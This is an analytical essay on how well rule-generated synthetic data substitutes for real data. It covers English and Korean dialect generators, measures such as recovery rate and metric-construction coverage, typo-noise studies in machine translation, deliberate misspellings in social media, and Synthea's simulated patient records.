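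Only Chicano and Indian English have corrected sets, and only for question answering. The largest drops were on rule-made Singapore English, where RoBERTa's score fell from 81.8 to 68.8 and the quality score of a program translating into German fell from 39.6 to 22.3. Ziems and colleagues suspect that much of the fall in question answering comes from missing prepositions and from "one" as a marker of relative clauses, as in "The cake John buy one always very nice to eat". The rule for "one" has no accuracy score. None of the annotators was Singaporean, so it is hard to say how much of the drop is due to Singapore English and how much to sentences that would also puzzle a Singaporean.

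### The case for writing rules anyway

The designers knew about many of these limits and had good reasons to go ahead, mainly that rules let them control what changes in the text. Researchers who want real dialect text often collect posts by location, but people in different places also write about different things, so a system may score lower because of an unfamiliar topic rather than the grammar. Rules change only the grammar, so any drop in the score is caused by the grammar.

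Rules also make errors traceable. Ziems and colleagues looked at 30 failures per dialect and found that some came from particular constructions. For example, when a rule moved part of a yes/no question to the front for emphasis, the model sometimes replied with a noun phrase, as if answering a "what" question. Misunderstanding one question could also lead to wrong answers to later questions that the rules had not changed.

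Artemova and colleagues similarly used their German rules to test six language models that interpret requests to voice assistants. The models still mostly identified what the user wanted, with accuracy falling by 4.6 points on average, but their scores for picking out details such as names, places and times fell by 21 points. These separate results are more useful to an engineer than a single overall score.

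On their project page, Ziems and colleagues say that rules are easy to adjust. A collection of real sentences slowly goes out of date as dialects change, but anyone can turn a rule-based feature up, down or off. The researchers also make users sign an agreement that lists the system's limitations and forbids using it for harassment or cultural appropriation. They advise developers to test any system meant for the public on plenty of data from the setting where people will use it, as well as on synthetic data.

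I give the most weight to the argument about control, but it depends on the altered sentences being real dialect. When a rule produces a sentence no speaker would say, the test measures how well a model handles malformed English. About a third of the altered Indian English questions had at least one such fault.

### A second opinion on the atlas

Even perfectly written rules would reproduce any errors in eWAVE. Oh and colleagues asked linguists and other native speakers to rate its features again, on the same four-point scale, for the English of several countries. On average, their ratings agreed with eWAVE's for only 34% of features. Agreement ranged from 18% for Indian English to 42% for Australian English.

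Those figures probably make eWAVE look worse than it is. The raters skipped the features that eWAVE marks as absent, which may have been the easiest to agree on, and a difference of one grade counted as disagreement. Australian English had only one rater. But a one-grade difference changes how often a rule fires from 30% to 60%, or from 60% to 100%. If the new ratings are closer to present usage, most of the rates that Multi-VALUE uses for these varieties are wrong.

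The raters also found that eWAVE can be too general to write rules from. For example, it records whether a variety has a special word for "you" when talking to several people, but not which word. Americans may say "y'all" and Australians "youse". Multi-VALUE's rule for this feature produces "y'all".

Oh and colleagues built a generator called DialectLLM, which they called MDial in the first version of the paper. It covers nine national varieties and changes vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar. In Irish English, for example, "linen closet" becomes "hot press". A language model applies the rules one at a time, following instructions that linguists have corrected. The program decides at random, once per conversation, whether each feature is available, so some conversations have it and others lack it altogether. This is a little closer to how speakers differ, but the program still decides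 on each feature separately, so it loses the links between features.

Native speakers of six varieties preferred DialectLLM's conversations to Trans-EnV's about 99% of the time. Trans-EnV is an earlier pipeline in which a language model applies eWAVE's features using guidelines written by another model. Its Irish speaker used "thou", which the Irish annotators considered archaic, and its Australian passage described restaurants as "your, like, goodest bet". Annotators were told to pick the less bad version if both were bad, and the comparison included neither Multi-VALUE nor real conversations.

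The raters also judged whether a chatbot should use each feature in its own replies, which eWAVE doesn't cover. For some dialects, they rejected as many as 90% of the features. Every rater agreed that people say "like" as a filler but that a chatbot shouldn't. When native speakers later compared two versions of chatbot replies, they preferred the one limited to approved features in 81% of pairs, preferred the one with the full range in 4%, and had no preference in the rest. Which features are appropriate depends on register, which a generator with one set of rates per dialect ignores.

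A model trained on DialectLLM's data learned something about real speech. Oh and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to tell the nine varieties apart in generated conversations, then tested it on the International Corpus of English, which contains real transcripts and letters. Before testing, they removed texts with giveaways such as "Sydney" or the name of the Nigerian currency.

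| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Generated conversations | 33% | 91% |
| Real texts | 39% | 58% |

Training improved accuracy on real texts about a third as much as on generated ones. Indian English improved most, from 44% to 90%, while Irish English fell from 31% to 29%, largely because the model had learned to treat "wee" as a sign of Scottish English. Irish people say "wee" too, so some of these mistakes arguably occur because the test accepts only one answer. When the researchers excluded texts whose only Irish clue was "wee", training raised accuracy on Irish English from 33% to 59%.

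### Fifty dialects of disinformation

Researchers still base large claims on Multi-VALUE. In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) applied Multi-VALUE's rules to nine collections of true and false news, claims and social media posts, producing about 195,000 samples in 50 dialects. They then tested 16 disinformation detectors. On human-written texts, most of the detectors trained for the task lost 1.4 to 3.6 points when the rules changed the dialect. They conclude that current detectors may disadvantage hundreds of millions of speakers.

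That may well be true, but all the evidence for it is rule output. Lucas and colleagues write that Multi-VALUE achieves more than 95% acceptability among native speakers, but 74 of the 92 rules with scores passed that mark, and whole questions in the two dialects that speakers reviewed scored 82.7% and 66.1%. The paper opens with an example in Jamaican Creole, although Multi-VALUE's designers had excluded creoles. One of its sample transformations turns "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are", which looks more like a program error than a feature of any dialect.

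Lucas and colleagues ran their own quality checks. Most measure how well the altered text keeps the meaning and wording of the original, and 94% of the samples passed. Another check used a language model to identify the dialect features in each text and compare them with eWAVE's entry for that dialect. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20 for texts by people and 0.10 for texts by AI. The language model may be poor at spotting features, but even then the check gives little evidence that the texts match their dialects.

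In an analysis of about 31,000 errors that the dialect rules caused, Lucas and colleagues found that the detectors flagged true content as false more than six times as often as they let false content through. The main trigger was unusual word forms, such as the prefix in "a-going". Real posts containing such forms would presumably trigger the same errors, but how often depends on how frequently people write them, and the generator's rates for applying its rules come from a four-grade scale for speech.

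The two teams disagree about the direction of the error. Ziems and colleagues expect rule-made text to be harder for a model than the real dialect, because it contains more dialect features than people use. Lucas and colleagues expect it to be easier, because real dialect also has its own words and ways of conducting a conversation, so they describe the losses they measured as a minimum. The 1.6-point difference on the corrected Indian questions supports the first view, but those questions had no dialect vocabulary, so the result can't rule out the second. A direct test would need a collection of disinformation that people had written in their own dialects, and Lucas and colleagues say none exists.

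## How much of the benefit of real data the rules recover

Korean has a large body of real dialect to compare with the rules' output, which Lucas and colleagues could not find for disinformation. AI Hub, a Korean data platform, publishes transcribed conversations from five regions. *Analysis of Korean Dialect Obstruents in a Large Corpus* (Lee, Kim and Chung, 2024) drew 1,203 hours of speech from Gyeongsang in the southeast and 1,015 hours from Jeolla in the southwest from the platform's recordings of speakers over 60 alone. With this material, Han could train one copy of a language model on real dialect and other copies on rule-made dialect, then give them all the same test.

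The dialects differ in words, sounds and endings. The standard question "eodi gasimnikka?" ("Where are you going?") becomes "eodi gasiyo?" in Jeolla, "wodi gaseyu?" in Chungcheong and "eodi gamsukkwa?" on Jeju Island (최, 1998, *방언* ["Dialect"]).

### One model, several training sets

Han's test, KoDialectBench, has 1,000 items, 200 from each of Gangwon, Gyeongsang, Jeolla, Chungcheong and Jeju. In the comprehension task, the model turns a dialect sentence into standard Korean. In identification, it names which of the five regions a sentence comes from. In generation, it rewrites a standard Korean sentence in a given region's dialect.

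Every copy began as Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters. Han trained one copy on 8,600 real examples, each pairing a dialect sentence with its standard equivalent. For the synthetic examples, a language model wrote standard Korean sentences and a program replaced words and endings with dialect forms. Han trained some copies on 8,600 of these and one on 26,600. Every copy had the same training settings, an even mix of the three tasks, and a single pass through the data.

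Two mistakes nearly spoiled the comparison. Han's first baseline was a compressed model from a different family, so the models being compared differed in more than their training data. When Han measured the right baseline, several results switched between gain and loss. Han then noticed that the "trained" model and the original gave identical probabilities to five decimal places, because the software running the models was ignoring the dialect training.

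### The recovery rate

The recovery rate is the improvement from synthetic data as a share of the improvement from real data:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{score after synthetic training} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score after real training} - \text{score before training}}$$

Before any dialect training, the model classified the region correctly 24.7% of the time, a little better than guessing. Training on real data raised this to 79.4%, a gain of 54.7 percentage points. Training on the large synthetic set raised it to 74.6%, a gain of 49.9 points, which is 91.2% of the gain from real data.

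| Ability | Before training | 26,600 synthetic examples | 8,600 real examples | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 50.7 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 63.7% |
| Identification | 24.7 | 74.6 | 79.4 | 91.2% |
| Generation | 45.2 | 59.0 | 64.2 | 72.4% |

The comprehension and generation scores use chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of characters an answer shares with a reference sentence. For generation, the reference is what a human speaker of the dialect said.

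Alignment researchers use nearly the same formula. Burns and colleagues train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and measure the "performance gap recovered". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines this as the strong model's gain over its weak teacher, divided by the gain it would have made with correct labels. The baseline is the teacher's score rather than the untrained student's score, which Han uses.

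The recovery rate depends a good deal on the lower reference point, which is the score the model would get without training. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025), the study Han considers closest to this one, reports the gap between synthetic and real data but no recovery rate. On sorting requests to a voice assistant into ten types, a small model scored 87.7 on average after training on the best generated sentences and 92.8 after training on as many real ones. If the model would have scored 10 without training, the recovery rate is 94%. If it would have scored 80, the rate is 60%. A score of 10 is more plausible because there are ten types to choose from, but readers can't work out the recovery rate from the five-point gap alone.

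Han's three rates probably differ because the tasks need different amounts of vocabulary. One familiar word can be enough to identify a region, as "wodi" is for Chungcheong in 최's example, so a model can ignore the words it doesn't know. To translate a sentence, it has to handle every word. The model's standard translation was exactly right 2.2% of the time at first, 11.6% with synthetic data and 24.7% with real data. By this measure the recovery rate is 42%, compared with 63.7% for the same answers when partial matches count.

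Older work on translation found a similar result. *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (2022) tested whether translation systems cope with differences in wording that don't change the meaning. Synthetic variations made the systems more robust, but far less than human-written variations did.

### A score above real data

Han also scored the generated sentences with a word list, a common way to measure dialect when human references are scarce. The number of forms listed per region ranges from 1,991 for Chungcheong to 12,790 for Jeju. "Dialectness" measures how many of the words are known regional forms, and "region match" measures how well those forms fit the requested region.

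The model trained on 26,600 synthetic examples recovered 92.3% of the benefit of real data on dialectness and 119.3% on region match, so it apparently matched the region better than a model trained on data from real speakers.

Han tested the list on 2,000 pairs of real sentences, and it scored the dialect sentence above its standard equivalent in 87% to 97% of pairs, depending on the region. But when Han removed every form that the rules could produce, no forms were left on the list for any of the five regions.

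This inflates the result. Suppose a model trained on real speech writes ten dialect words, six of which are on the list. A model trained only on forms the rules produce writes seven dialect words, all of which are on the list. The second model scores higher, seven to six, even though it wrote fewer dialect words. When scored against human references, no version of Han's model trained on synthetic data beat the one trained on real data.

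The same reversal can happen without a word list. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) trained speech recognisers on real recordings of children or on cloned voices, which come from a learned model rather than from rules. On cloned test voices, one recogniser trained on clones got 3.2% of words wrong, compared with 3.8% for the one trained on real children. A developer who tested only on clones would therefore have chosen the clone-trained recogniser, even though it got 20.6% of words wrong on real children from the same collection, compared with 14.6% for the other.

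### Withholding a fifth of the forms

The overlap between the rules and the scoring list may not have caused the high score. To test whether it did, Han let the rules use only 80% of the dialect forms and reserved the other 20% for scoring. Han split the forms at random before generating any training data, balancing the two parts by region, frequency and how strongly a form marks its region.

Keeping the two parts separate took some work. A public dictionary was supplying withheld forms. A form withheld in one region could also enter through another region's rules, so Han banned the withheld words in every region and then removed any training sentence in which the program had still added one.

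Both models in this comparison trained on 8,600 synthetic examples, with the same mix of tasks and regions:

| Recovery rate | Rules could use every form | Rules lacked 20% of forms |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectness, withheld forms only | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Region match, withheld forms only | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Comprehension | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identification | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Generation, against human references | 67.9% | 70.2% |

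So the model learned the dialect words it was shown and hardly any others. Even with thousands of Jeju forms to learn from, it did not infer what the missing ones were likely to be. Yet it did no worse on the three tasks when they were measured without the word list. The small rises in those rows are no larger than the differences Han saw between two training runs with different random seeds.

A few withheld forms remained in the training data, where 2.8% of sentences had a word with an ending that the scoring program would count. If anything, this leak should have raised the score on withheld forms, so it is unlikely to explain the fall. Han also drew a second, separate set of synthetic sentences, which gave almost the same results, 8.4% for dialectness and 28.1% for region match.

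The generation row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score based on shared characters also rewards a model for leaving the sentence alone. Park, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech*, give an example about medicinal herbs on Jeju. One translation repeated the standard sentence with a single tiny change and scored 67.8 on a variant of chrF. Another tried three dialect forms and scored 36.8. (The forms were from the wrong dialect, so it deserved to lose some marks, though hardly to a copy.)

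Han's model changed its sentences less without the withheld forms. Its score for preserving the original meaning, which goes up as a model alters less, rose from 80.9 to 87.4. The model may have lost points for missing dialect words and regained them by copying the original text. Comprehension has a milder form of the same problem, since much of a dialect sentence already matches its standard version. Testing a program that returns its input unchanged would show how large the effect is. Identification does not have this problem, and recovery did not fall there either.

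### Metric-construction coverage

Han's name for the overlap is metric-construction coverage, the share of forms on the scoring list that the rules can also produce:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{\text{number of scored forms that the rules can produce}}{\text{number of scored forms}}$$

If a scoring list has 1,000 forms and the rules can produce 750 of them, the coverage is 0.75. Han's original list had coverage of 1 in every region.

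To see how the result depends on coverage, Han took dialect forms that the rules lacked from the human sentences in the test. Han then built scoring lists of 1,168 forms per region, varying the share that came from the rules, with 200 random lists at each share. Han scored the same model sentences with every list.

| Coverage | Median recovery rate for dialectness | Range across the middle 95% of lists |
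|---|---|---|
| 0 | −55% | −191% to 10% |
| 0.25 | −1% | −70% to 41% |
| 0.5 | 33% | −8% to 64% |
| 0.75 | 59% | 30% to 80% |
| 1 | 85% | 74% to 97% |

The same set of sentences can therefore support almost any conclusion about the rules, from excellent to harmful. A negative rate means the model used the listed forms less after synthetic training than before, perhaps because it had learned to use the rules' forms instead.

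The figure of −55% is only a rough estimate, though. At zero coverage, even the model trained on real speech scored only 0.015 above the untrained one, a third of its lead at full coverage. Dividing by such a small number makes the rate vary widely from one list to the next. The zero-coverage lists are independent of the rules but don't separate the models well. Han concludes that there is still no evaluator that does both, and suggests building one from a source outside the corpus, such as a published dialect dictionary.

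Even a good dictionary would leave gaps. *경상북도 방언 이야기* ("The story of the North Gyeongsang dialect"; 이, 2005) lists more than twenty local words for playing house, and many words from the Sangju area that the standard Korean dictionary lacks, including ones for fog, dandelions and ticks. One of the words for playing house, also missing from the dictionary, appears in a well-known poet's work, where even literary critics often fail to understand it.

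### Repairs that did not help

Before finding the overlap, Han had tried to make the generator more realistic. One change gave the variants of a word the same frequencies as in real speech. Another replaced the single firing rate with three, like Multi-VALUE's rating tiers, so that forms that mark a region more clearly appeared more often. A third varied the amount of dialect per sentence to match the spread in real sentences. None appreciably changed recovery.

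Even applying the rules at every opportunity was not enough, because they covered too few dialect features. The rules could not produce a third to a half of the dialect forms that Han collected from the test sentences, depending on the region.

This inventory ceiling makes it misleading to tune a generator by its average amount of dialect. If half the forms are missing, the program can match the real average only by overusing the forms it has, which makes the frequencies of individual words wrong.

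Han also found a mismatch in register between the dialect forms, which came from conversation, and the standard sentences, which the language model had written in the style of prose. As a result, rules for casual endings and everyday words had only 22% to 62% as many places to apply as in real speech. In Jeolla, for example, they applied at a rate of 5.4%, compared with 23.2% in real speech.

The remedy was simple. In a small trial, prose sentences gave the rules 39% as many openings as real speech did, and asking the language model for casual utterances raised this to 80%. (Asking it directly for dialect vocabulary worked less well.) Han then trained one model on 8,600 examples made from prose and another on 8,600 made from casual sentences. The recovery rates, worked out from Han's scores, are:

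| Recovery rate | Written sentences | Casual sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectness, original word list | 64% | 75% |
| Region match, original word list | 83% | 99% |
| Comprehension | 66% | 64% |
| Identification | 70% | 71% |
| Generation, against human references | 66% | 68% |

The repair was a clear success as measured by the word list, but the other three rates moved by about two points or less, well within the difference between two training runs. A developer who relied on the list would have kept making such changes, believing the model was learning more dialect.

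Tripling the synthetic data clearly improved only identification, where recovery rose from 71.3% to 91.2%. Comprehension barely changed (64.2% and 63.7%), and generation's rise from 67.9% to 72.4% could be chance. The larger set also meant three times as many training steps, so the extra training may have mattered as much as the extra sentences. Oh and colleagues saw a much steeper rise when they tested a model on dialogues from their own generator. Its accuracy at choosing the reply in the right dialect went from 47% with about 1% of their training data to 93% with 10%. Scores are most likely to improve with more data when the test comes from the same generator, like Han's word list.

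### What could move the percentages

Han trained most of the models only once. Han repeated one of the 8,600-example runs with a new random seed, and the recovery rate changed by 6.2 points for comprehension, 2.0 for identification and 4.9 for generation. One repeat gives only a rough idea of chance variation, but it is enough to show that a fall from 91.8% to 8.1% is not due to chance and that a difference of three or four points in comprehension means little. The two models in the withheld-forms experiment also shared only about two-thirds of their source sentences, so the missing forms were not quite the only difference between them.

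No Korean speaker judged any of the output. The human references partly make up for this, but each shows only how one person would phrase a sentence. 이 reports that people in North Gyeongsang ask an older man where he is going with "ganikkyeo" around Andong, "ganeunggyo" around Gyeongju and "gayeo" around Sangju and Gimcheon. Locals can tell which town a speaker is from by this word alone. Han's test treats all of Gyeongsang, north and south, as one region, so a model that answered in good Andong dialect would lose points against a reference from Gyeongju.

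The penalty also applies to the model trained on real speech, and it is hard to say whether it raises or lowers the recovery rate. *Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation* (2025) dealt with the problem by having native speakers judge whether each answer was in the dialect and sounded natural, and by accepting any spelling with the right pronunciation. Marking even a few hundred of Han's sentences this way would tell us more than another automatic score.

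The test may also favour real data. Its items come from the same recordings as the real training examples, so the model trained on those examples had already been trained on the same topics and transcription habits. Han had each model rewrite six new sentences from outside the recordings for all five regions. The model trained on synthetic data more often gave five different versions of a sentence, while the model trained on real data more often recovered the original when translating its own dialect output back into standard Korean. For a formal customer-service sentence, the model trained on real data returned the same text for every region. Han counts this as ignoring the request, but a Korean company would quite possibly use the same sentence everywhere. As 최 points out, a dialect is everything its speakers say, including what they share with the standard.

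A single percentage per ability also doesn't show how much variation survives. Han measured how far each model altered a sentence, without using a word list. Models trained on real speech changed sentences 56% as much as people do, and models trained on synthetic data 45% as much. The gap was larger for variation between regions. Speakers of some dialects depart much further from the standard than others, and the model trained on real speech kept 76% of that spread, compared with 31% for the model trained on rule output. Because every item is a separate sentence, the test cannot measure whether either model would keep up one speaker's habits through a conversation.

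These rules had an unusual advantage because Han's program extracted them word by word from the labels in the real recordings. This produced more than 3,000 forms for the smallest region and almost 14,000 for the largest. Most people who write rules do so because they have no such recordings. Working from a grammar book or from memory, they would have a much shorter list, and a shortage of forms was the only fault that adjusting the rates could not fix.

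## Rule-made typing errors and patient records compared with real ones

Han's synthetic Korean fell short mainly because the rules lacked some forms, and adjusting how often they were applied did little to help. Typing errors are a good test of whether this holds more widely. Their rules are short enough for researchers to add or remove one and measure the effect, and real mistakes are recorded in places such as Wikipedia's edit histories.

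### Scrambled letters

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested programs that translate TED talks into English. They damaged the French, German and Czech input with four rules:

| Rule | "noise" becomes |
|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters inside the word | nosie |
| Scramble everything between the first and last letters | nisoe |
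| Scramble the whole word | iones |
| Replace one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard | noide |

They took real errors from Wikipedia edits and from the writing of language learners. A program put these into the same talks by replacing every word that had a recorded misspelling, about 40% of the words in French and German and half in Czech. This gave the talks far more errors than most people make.

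The BLEU scores below are for one model's translations from German. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one.

| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled words | Keyboard slips | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled words | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard slips | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
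| Both of these | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| Real errors | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |

Training on errors made by a rule prepared the model very well for that rule's errors but hardly at all for real ones. Training on scrambling and keyboard slips together added 1.6 points on real errors, while training on real errors added 20.6. The rules therefore recovered 8% of the gain from real errors, compared with 64% to 91% in Han's Korean results. The rate was 7% in French, and in Czech the two rules made the model slightly worse.

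These rates are probably too low. The real errors in training and testing came from the same list, which for German covered only 1,344 words with two or three misspellings each. The model trained on real errors had therefore probably seen nearly every misspelling in the test. It would not have that advantage with a new person's typing. Still, 1.6 points is a small gain by any comparison.

Belinkov and Bisk also built a model that ignores the order of the letters in a word, so scrambling cannot affect it. It scored 27.5 on scrambled German and 9.4 on German with real errors. None of the four rules is based on sound or removes letters, but when Belinkov and Bisk checked about 40 of the real German errors by hand, a third came from how words sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" ("nevertheless"), and another third were missing letters, as in "Babysiter".

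### Dropped and added letters

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) used the same talks and the same sources of real errors, but different rules. Its program deleted a letter ("whle" for "whale"), inserted one ("wxhale"), replaced one ("whalz") or swapped two ("wahle"). It made each type of error in 10% of the words and left the other 60% unchanged.

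A model trained on clean text scored 34.2 on clean German and 12.5 on German with as many real errors as the list allowed. Training with the four rules raised the score on the text with errors to 23.3, recovering half of the lost quality. It recovered 28% of the loss in French and about 20% in Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than a point.

Most of that benefit is for very badly spelled text. The rules added 3.4 points when about 10% of the German words had real errors, but only 0.2 points when 2.4% did, a rate probably closer to ordinary writing.

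Karpukhin and colleagues then trained German models with one rule at a time, and with each rule left out. These are the scores on real errors, where no rules gave 12.5 and all four gave 23.3:

| Rule | This rule alone | The other three without it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Insert a letter | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Replace a letter | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Swap two letters | 14.0 | 23.1 |

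Most of the gain disappears when the deletion rule is left out. Leaving out any rule also reduces the number of altered words, but leaving out the swap rule makes little difference, so the number of altered words cannot explain the loss.

All of Belinkov and Bisk's rules keep a word the same length. The models in both studies recognise a word partly by matching short runs of letters. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that deletions and insertions help because they shift the letters that follow, which forces the model to tolerate letters in unexpected places. The studies differed in other ways, including the type of model and the share of words left clean. But the comparison within Karpukhin and colleagues' study shows that the choice of rules was enough to reduce a large gain to a small one.

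Random deletion still imitates human spelling errors poorly. People tend to leave out letters they cannot hear, such as the second "t" in "Trotzdem", which gives "Trozdem". Random deletion is just as likely to drop the "z" and produce "Trotdem".

The same training made no significant difference on Reddit posts. Scores went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English. Karpukhin and colleagues call this result preliminary, but their explanation, that spelling errors are not especially common in those posts, is plausible. The posts are difficult because of new words, foreign terms, emoticons and abbreviations that writers use on purpose, such as "catho" for "catholique".

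### Misspelling on purpose

Some people also misspell words on purpose. In *CRYPTEXT*, Le, Yiran and colleagues (2023) collected over two million spellings from social media and other public datasets and grouped them by sound. Their examples include "democRATs" and "repubLIEcans", which insult a party, and "suic1de", which gets past a platform's filters. People also repeat letters ("porrrrn") or add hyphens ("mus-lim").

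A rule that inserts one random letter into "republicans" would produce "republiecans" about once in 300 tries. More seriously, it would do so as often in friendly posts as in hostile ones, even though the spelling is a clue to the writer's attitude. When Le and colleagues searched Twitter for "democrats" in November 2021, 67% of the tweets they found were negative. Adding the respellings to the search raised the figure to 87%. For "vaccine", it rose from 46% to 61%.

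The CrypText system can insert these spellings into other text to test programs such as toxicity detectors. People have used all of these spellings, which solves the problem of missing forms. But the system picks the words and spellings at random, so it could put "repubLIEcans" in the party's own press release. When the system altered a quarter of the text, the accuracy of Perspective, a popular toxicity detector, fell by nearly 10%. The drop on real posts could be larger or smaller, depending on who uses these spellings and where.

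### Three hundred ways to say it

People also vary their wording without making any mistake. Duolingo, a language-learning company, has published several thousand English sentences with an average of 300 acceptable translations per sentence, drawn from its users' answers. *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* uses this data in reverse, so that a program has to translate any of these versions back into the same English sentence. The Japanese for "She returned the book to me", for example, can use a masculine word for "me" or an informal verb without changing the English.

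The researchers fine-tuned a large translation model on different sets of sentences. The rule-made set contained the most common wording of each sentence and nine altered copies. For Hungarian and Portuguese, the rules randomly changed letters and capitalization. For Japanese, the researchers studied real examples and wrote more realistic rules, which switched between masculine and feminine pronouns, dropped unnecessary pronouns and added particles for emphasis.

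| Further training | Hungarian | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 44.6 | 49.5 |
| Most common wording only | 52.7 | 55.8 | 51.2 |
| Most common wording and nine rule-made copies | 51.3 | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| Ten human wordings | 65.9 | 65.2 | 67.3 |

Measured from the untrained model, the rules recovered 12% of the benefit of human wordings in Hungarian, 19% in Portuguese and 53% in Japanese. In Japanese, the second row shows that the most common wording alone did just as well, so the nine altered copies added nothing. The model improved because it was training on Duolingo's kind of sentence, not because the rules were more realistic. A recovery rate can therefore include gains that come from the real sentences the rules started from.

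### Random errors and real dialect

In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (August 2026), Srivastava and Chiang connect typing errors with dialect. They trained Llama-2-7B, an older language model, further on German, Italian and Arabic web text, with and without artificial changes. They then trained simple classifiers on the model's output for the standard languages and tested the classifiers on real dialects, in tasks such as identifying what someone wants from a voice assistant.

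Language models break text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before processing it. This model keeps the German word "heute" ("today") as a single piece but splits the South Tyrolean "heinte" into two, "he" and "inte". It also splits a random misspelling such as "helte" into two. In standard German, 49% of words break into three or more pieces, compared with 57% in dialect and 56% in standard text with a random error in every fourth word. In Italian, the random errors matched dialect less closely, with 57% of words breaking into three or more pieces compared with 75% in dialect.

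One of Srivastava and Chiang's comparisons is evidence against the idea that the errors help because they break words up as dialect does, and they do not claim this themselves. They also trained the model on correctly spelled text, changing only where words were broken into pieces, by about as much as the errors did. The table shows the improvement over the original model in points, with averages calculated from their scores.

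| Additional training text | German voice requests | Average of nine dialect tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Same spelling, different breaks | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Some pieces replaced at random | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Sound changes modelled on dialects | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Random letter errors | 10.1 | 4.3 |

Changing only the breaks helped less than leaving the text unaltered. Random errors helped most where the model had come to represent a dialect sentence and its standard version more similarly, with a correlation of 0.81. The errors may therefore work by teaching the model that a word's spelling can change while its meaning stays the same, whether or not the new spelling resembles a real dialect. Roboticists rely on a similar effect when they randomly vary a simulator's settings.

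Random errors also beat the imitation of dialect sounds in eight of the nine tests, though some of the differences were small. So rules that imitate people more closely are not necessarily more useful for training. The realistic Japanese rules added nothing, while random letter errors, which resemble no dialect, helped the most. But random misspellings would be a poor test of how well a system handles speakers of South Tyrolean.

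The benefit was also limited. Unaltered text accounts for about two-thirds of the average gain, and the best model still understood only 71% of requests in German dialects, compared with 96% in standard German. Srivastava and Chiang had no model trained on real dialect, so their results can't be used to calculate a recovery rate.

### Patients as flowcharts

Patient records are harder to generate with rules than typing errors are, because a record covers a lifetime and each event affects later ones. Synthea's rules are flowcharts called modules. In the ear infection module, a child's chance of infection depends on age. An infection leads to a doctor's visit, and the visit leads to an antibiotic or a painkiller, each with its own probability. Experts write the modules from clinical guidelines, published research and public statistics.

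In *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019) checked 1.2 million imaginary Massachusetts residents generated by Synthea against four measures that US health programmes use to judge quality of care.

| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible adults screened for colorectal cancer | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission for COPD, a chronic lung disease | 0.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
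| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Patients with high blood pressure who have it under control | 0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

(The paper's figures are not entirely consistent. Its abstract puts the screening rate at 63%. A broader count of deaths, which includes all admissions of people with COPD, appears as both 4.7% and 5.7%.)

Synthea simulated the average patient well. Its screening rate was close to the national rate, and its population had about the right ages and prevalence of high blood pressure (31%, compared with 33% nationally). But 63% of its adults were obese, compared with 23% in Massachusetts, perhaps because patients who became obese never lost weight.

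Synthea's simulated treatment outcomes were much worse. Li's slides from January 2019, *Issues With Synthea Generated Patient Data for Use in Clinical Quality Measure*, explain why the figure for blood pressure was zero. Once a patient was diagnosed with high blood pressure, the module produced only readings of 140/90 or higher, even after medication, so none of the 241,311 patients with the condition ever got better. Anyone who checked only how many people had the condition would have thought the module was accurate, because the missing variation was within each patient over time.

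Synthea's zero rate of surgical complications is based on only 207 operations, but at the Massachusetts rate about six of them would have led to complications, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in 400. Synthea's codes directly included only pneumonia among the eight complications that the measure counts, which is the same fault as a dialect generator having no rule for "ain't".

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the guidelines, which describe what doctors should do. Quality measures exist because doctors often do something else. The death rate for COPD ranged from 5.2% to 9.3% among real Massachusetts hospitals, and Synthea did not reproduce such differences in outcomes. Chen and colleagues are less sure that Synthea misses differences between regions, because only the screening rate in Massachusetts was far from the national figure.

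*Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* reports that Synthea's developers had compared their synthetic diabetes patients with public statistics and found errors in age at diagnosis, rates by race, accompanying illnesses and survival. Treatment could also be too uniform. A poster by LeGrand, Hodges and Fabian reports that every asthma patient received the same inhaler, regardless of age.

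### Repairs to the modules

Some of this has improved. *Info about medications*, a discussion among Synthea's users, describes blood pressure that is high before the first prescription and normal afterwards, because the program now takes medication into account. Only a repeat of the 2019 comparison would show whether the share of patients with controlled blood pressure is now near 70% or has jumped from 0% to 100%. Other drugs still have no effect unless someone has written a rule for them. The Alzheimer's drugs, for example, appear in a patient's record but don't change the patient's test scores.

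CodeRx (2021) built a tool that varies the medicines in a Synthea module according to a national survey of what Americans use. Synthea's *Releases* page lists new inhaler modules by LeGrand in version 3.2.0. Together, these changes are like giving a dialect generator more forms and measured rates of use.

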